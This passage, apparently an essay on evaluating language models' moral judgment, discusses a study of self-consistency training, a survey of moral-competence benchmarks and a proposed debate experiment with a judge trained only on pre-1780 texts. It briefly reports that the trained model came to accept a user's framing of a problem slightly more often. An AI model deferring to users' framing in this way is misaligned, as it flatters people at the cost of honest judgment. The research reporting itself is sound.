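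Consistency is a poor substitute for known answers when training a model's moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model to write moral arguments that it would itself rate highly, hoping to improve its judgment. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous scenarios in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

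Some philosophers doubt that contested moral questions have a single right answer to calibrate against. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. They object that reasonable people can disagree about many of these cases. They would prefer to ask whether a verdict is reasonable, which only ten of the papers did. That standard would identify a judge who approved of torture for fun, but it couldn't show whether debate favours the truth about abortion or eating meat, because reasonable people defend both sides.

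A harder test would use questions that people once disputed and now mostly agree about. In principle, researchers could train a judge only on texts written before 1780, so that it shared many of the prejudices of the time, and have two modern models debate the slave trade in front of it, swapping sides. The judge would start out leaning towards the wrong answer, which was then the respectable one. A win for abolition would therefore be much better evidence that true moral positions have an advantage than the same verdict from a model trained on two centuries of condemnation of slavery.
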